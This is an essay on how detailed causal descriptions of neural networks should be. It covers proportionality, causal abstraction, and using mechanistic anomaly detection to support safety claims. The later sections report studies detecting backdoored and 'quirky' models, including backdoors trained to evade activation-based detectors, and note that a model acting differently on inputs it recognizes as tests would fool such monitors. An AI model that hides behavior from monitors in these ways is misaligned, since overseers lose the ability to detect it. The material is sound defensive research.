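The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet is too specific a cause, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red, and its being colored is too general, because the pigeon would have ignored blue. James Woodward later built a similar requirement into his theory of causation, in which causes are things one could change to change the effect. A description should include the differences that matter to the effect and omit the rest.

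The effect to be explained might be that the model outputs "sat" after the prompt "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The output is the same whether the induction head gives "sat" 91% or 93% of its attention, so the description should omit the percentage. The output does depend on which token the head copies, so "it copies an earlier token" is too vague. If the effect is instead the exact probability of "sat", the percentage matters. Proportionality therefore gives a clear answer once the researcher has chosen an effect and a set of alternatives to compare.

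The right level of detail can change with the alternatives considered. In the bracket-matching networks of Friedman and colleagues, a proportional description for familiar strings would leave out most of the directions in a head's vectors, but the network needed those directions on new arrangements of brackets. Woodward distinguishes proportionality from stability, which is how well a causal relationship holds up when background conditions change. Predicting behavior on untested inputs depends on stability, and a researcher can learn about stability only by changing the conditions.

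### The scale with the most effective causes

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed in 2013 that a coarse description of a system can have stronger causal relationships than a detailed one, and called this causal emergence. Their measure, effective information, is the number of bits the system's next state gives about which state it was set to, when it is set to each possible state equally often. Their rule is to choose the level of detail at which this number is largest.

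For example, a system might have four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it jumps at random to one of those three, while D always stays D. With all four states, the effective information is 0.81 bits. Merging A, B and C into a single state, G, raises the effective information to 1 bit, because G always stays G and D always stays D. The coarse description scores higher because it leaves out the random jumps, which carry no information about the past.

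But the two calculations use different interventions. The experimenter sets the system to D a quarter of the time in the detailed version and half the time in the coarse one. If the detailed version also used D half the time and split the rest evenly among A, B and C, it would score 1 bit too. Merging states can't create information, so the coarse description can't score higher than the detailed one when their interventions match.

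The same problem arises with a neural network's activations. If the researcher sets every possible state equally often, many will be states that no real input produces, and the network's behavior in them may be irrelevant to its use. If the researcher uses only states that real inputs produce, the best scale depends on which inputs those are. To predict behavior on untested inputs, the researcher would have to weight each state by how often those inputs will produce it, which requires knowing a good deal about them in advance.

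### Descriptions that vary by input

All three rules are normally used to choose one description for a whole set of inputs. If a network works differently on different inputs, a single detailed description will have low coverage at any scale. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) assign different simple descriptions to different inputs.

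Their first task was adding three numbers between 1 and 10, which allows 1,000 inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it always gave the right sum, then looked for seven quantities in its layers: the three numbers, the three sums of two numbers, and the total. They tested each with interchange interventions, which swap in activations from another input, and measured faithfulness as the share of swaps that had the predicted result.

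The network held the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and only their total by layer 11, with a gradual change in between. The sum of the first two numbers fit better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads left to right, but no partial sum fit every input. The description "this layer contains whatever determines the answer" fit perfectly everywhere, but Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it implies nothing about the intermediate steps.

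They then combined descriptions. For each candidate, they recorded which pairs of inputs passed the swap test in both directions, in one, or in neither. An algorithm ranked inputs by how often their swaps succeeded and added them to a group while the group's average stayed above a chosen threshold. It kept the description that explained the most inputs, removed those inputs, and repeated the process with the rest. It assigned any remaining inputs to the trivial model. Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs with a nontrivial description "strength", which corresponds to coverage at a required level of faithfulness.

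The second task was evaluating logical formulas such as NOT (X AND NOT Y), with 64 possible inputs. When every swap had to succeed, no single description in the comparisons Pîslar and colleagues report covered more than about half the inputs at layer 10. One combination of descriptions covered 75%, and another covered 88% (56 of 64). The second combination assumed that for some inputs the layer stores whether the formula negates X directly, and for others it stores the value of X after both the inner and outer negations. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, every description covered all 64 inputs, alone or combined. At layer 7 in the addition task, combinations also did better than single descriptions at thresholds of 90% and above, but not at 80%.

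The choice of threshold therefore matters as much as the choice of description. A researcher who accepts one failed swap in five can describe the whole task with one simple rule, but may not notice that the network processes some inputs differently.

These results show that mixtures can fit known inputs better, but not that they predict behavior on untested inputs better. Pîslar and colleagues formed the groups using swaps over all the inputs, then reported success on those same swaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish accuracy on known data, which this measures, from fruitfulness, which is success on data that wasn't available when someone wrote the explanation. A search for inputs on which a description never fails will also pick up some that pass by luck. One could check for this by forming groups from half the inputs and predicting which description fits each of the others.

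The method also produces a list of inputs, not a rule for sorting new ones. As an example of such a rule, Pîslar and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that adds in a different order depending on whether the first number is small, medium or large. A researcher could check that condition before running the network, but they don't report finding a condition like it. Rai and colleagues' clusters of prompts also lack a rule for sorting new inputs.

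*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used an earlier, stricter version of the idea. It looked for the largest set of examples, out of 1,000 from a language-reasoning task, in which every pair passed the swap test in both directions. Pîslar and colleagues considered this too rigid because a single failed swap keeps two examples from being in the same set.

### Measuring faithfulness where it matters

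Another option is to keep one description and choose where it has to be accurate. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) start from description length but don't add its two parts. In ordinary statistics, the data are noisy, so a model that leaves some surprise may be better than one that fits perfectly. A network's weights contain no such noise, and researchers know them exactly, so they treat faithfulness as a requirement. The researcher sets the largest acceptable error, then looks for the least complex description that stays within that limit.

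The description must be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does, within the tolerance. This rules out true but empty statements such as "this component is a mathematical function". The researcher also chooses the inputs on which to measure the error, so the description can be accurate "where it matters while permitting abstraction elsewhere". Measuring error on natural text tests whether the description matches ordinary behavior, and measuring it under interventions tests whether the description identifies the correct causes.

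For prediction, the natural subset to choose would be the inputs the model will receive in use, though a researcher has to foresee those inputs and obtain examples. The requirement doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen subset. The tolerance applies to each component separately, so small errors could still grow over many layers, as they do in the worst-case bounds for compact proofs. The framework is theoretical so far. Its complexity measure also includes the effort of relating components to human concepts, which varies from person to person.

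### Enough detail to imply the claim

A safety argument only needs a description of the network that implies a particular claim, so it rarely needs the best overall description, and safety claims often don't depend on exact predictions.

Suppose a company uses a model to extract answers from contracts and wants to claim that the output is always a token from the context, so the model can't introduce a name or figure that the contract doesn't contain. The claim doesn't specify which token the model picks, so any true description of the copying is detailed enough if it implies the claim.

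Several mechanisms can together explain why a broad claim about the output is true. In the invented example used earlier to compare coverage and specificity, the output was a context token in 40% of texts, but the last-match rule was true of only 10%, so it would explain only a quarter of those cases. Suppose that a second mechanism picks out a name that hasn't been repeated and controls the output on a further 12% of texts, and a third repeats the heading of a list and controls the output on another 8%. Together, the three explain why the output is a context token on 30% of texts, although no detailed description is true of more than 12%. The statement "one of these three mechanisms determines the output" is less specific than a description of any one of them, but it still implies that the output comes from the context.

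A prediction can also require detail about components outside the described mechanism. "Some heads copy tokens from the context" doesn't imply that the top prediction will be a token from the context, because another part of the network might raise the logit of an outside token even more. The researcher must add that nothing else in the network outweighs the copying. This is an idealization about every other component, and it is probably the hardest part to establish. In uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's tests, for instance, activity from outside the indirect object circuit sometimes made "them" the top prediction.

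The least detailed description that implies a claim is the claim itself, but restating a claim provides no evidence for it. A description of the mechanism is useful if it is easier to check than the claim, or if it gives some reason to expect the claim to hold on new inputs. Some simple-sounding claims require a lot of detail. For example, whether "the model never repeats a password from the context" is true depends on exactly which tokens the model copies and when, and a description that is true of 99% of inputs is not enough to establish "never".

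Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss a similar choice in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), a guide to judging whether a policy that worked in one place will work in another. One of their examples is a program that taught mothers how to feed young children. It seemed to succeed in Tamil Nadu, India, but a similar program in Bangladesh had disappointing results. In many Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what. The concrete claim that teaching mothers improves children's nutrition didn't hold in Bangladesh. The more abstract claim that teaching whoever controls a child's food improves the child's nutrition could be true in both places.

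Cartwright and Hardie call this moving up and down a ladder of abstraction. An abstract claim is more likely to hold in new settings, but acting on it requires working out what it means locally, in this case who controls the food. They also stress support factors, the other conditions a cause needs to work. For the contract tool, one support factor is that the contract contains the answer. "The model copies the answer from the document" might hold for thousands of test contracts and fail on the first one that leaves out the termination date, even if the copying mechanism hasn't changed.

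### Noticing inputs outside a description's scope

Even a loose description holds only for some inputs, and researchers often can't say in advance which ones. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect when the network is processing an input unusually, as the input arrives. Researchers record the network's internal activity on a trusted set of inputs where it behaves normally, then flag new inputs that produce different activity. This doesn't require a full description of the normal mechanism. ARC has called it the most promising approach it knows for distinguishing mechanisms.

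Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on two models. They had trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with four Alice-type names. The test used hard questions and twelve new names of each type, so every test prompt was unfamiliar to the detectors, which had to pick out the ones on which the model used the faulty rule.

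The table gives the average AUROC (0.5 is chance) across the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

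The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but no detector worked on every task and model. Detection scores were low for Llama on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks because it didn't learn to answer differently for the two groups. Detection was still close to chance on the populations and sentiment tasks, where Llama did learn to answer differently. On the science questions, the correct answers also switched from almost all "true" in the easy set to almost all "false" in the hard set, so normal cases may have looked unusual too.

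Using several detectors would have limited benefit because most of those based on activations made almost the same distinctions, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 in two comparisons. Detectors based on the estimated effects of ablation differed more, but simply combining them with the others didn't improve the results. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique may be useful when the stakes are low but needs better detectors and better tests before anyone relies on it when the stakes are high.

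In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how the loss changes on each trusted example and on the new input, using the network's own answer as the label. If the new input's loss rises and falls with a trusted example's, the two inputs probably depend on the same weights. If it moves independently of the trusted examples' losses, the method flags the new input. They reason that a hidden behavior that leaves normal performance intact must depend largely on weight changes that barely affect normal behavior. The method doesn't compare activations, partly because an attacker can design inputs that produce normal-looking ones.

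Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors. On image models, it averaged 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, against 0.83 for the next best method, on a scale that rewards stopping attacks and penalizes lost accuracy. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor they tried, including in models trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors. They describe their results on unfamiliar and adversarial images as preliminary.

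A backdoor is a favorable case for anomaly detection because someone has deliberately added a separate mechanism. The bracket and indirect object experiments suggest that the same heads often stay in use on new inputs but behave a little differently, which is probably harder to detect. When anomalies are rare, there would also be many false alarms, even at an AUROC of 0.98. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for counterfactual simulation, a detector set to catch 80% of anomalies would flag about 2% of normal inputs. If one input in 1,000 were anomalous, only about one flag in 25 would be real.

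An anomaly detector also works at its own level of detail, which may not suit the claim. For example, it might flag a text because the model copied the earliest match instead of the latest, which doesn't matter if the claim is only that the output comes from the context. Counterfactual simulation can be better targeted when researchers know the relevant variable. Both methods can stop a bad output from reaching anyone, but they can't forecast it.

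### A procedure that combines these ideas

The following procedure is a synthesis of the proposals above. No published study seems to have tested it as a whole.

1. Write down the claim, the inputs it should cover, and whether it means "usually" or "never". For the contract tool, this might be "on English-language contracts of up to 50 pages that contain the answer, at least 99% of outputs are tokens from the contract".
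2. Look for the loosest account of the mechanism that implies the claim and that interventions can test. Add a detail only if the claim would no longer follow without it.
3. List what the account leaves out or treats as irrelevant, and deliberately vary it. For the contract tool, that includes the distance between the question and the answer, rare names, repeated clauses, and the activity of components outside the copying heads.
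4. Where the account fails, look for a condition that someone can check on the input itself, and write a separate account for each side of it. Use one set of inputs to find the condition and another to score it.
5. Predict the results on a kind of input that played no part in the earlier steps, and record the predictions before running the network. Count the failures for each class of input separately.
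6. In use, withhold or review any output whose input fails the conditions or that a detector flags. Go back to step 2 when the flagged cases reveal a new kind of failure.

Description length can help in step 4 by limiting how many conditions the researcher adds. Each new condition should reduce surprise on the scoring inputs by more than it adds to the description's length. Without this limit, the researcher could end up with a lookup table of the test set. Step 2 is based on proportionality, with the claim treated as the effect.

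Steps 3 and 5 depend on which kinds of input the researcher thinks of. Someone who never thinks of scanned contracts with garbled text won't vary that factor or hold it back as a test, and the claim could fail on those contracts. For a network as small as the one that finds the largest of four numbers, a proof can replace these steps because it covers every input.

Step 2 may not produce a usable account. Even the least detailed account that implies the claim could be too detailed to hold on many inputs, or the assumption that nothing else in the network matters could fail too often. The researcher then has to weaken the claim or restrict the inputs, and either can make the claim too weak to be useful. For example, a company might learn that its tool quotes reliably only from contracts under five pages, when most of its contracts are longer.

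Step 6 is a weak safeguard on current evidence. Johnston and colleagues' detectors were close to chance on several tasks, and the stronger results of Keenan and colleagues come mostly from planted backdoors. Both methods also assume that the model behaved normally on the trusted inputs. If it behaved badly on some of them, for instance because it recognized them as tests, the detector would treat the same behavior as normal when the model is in use.
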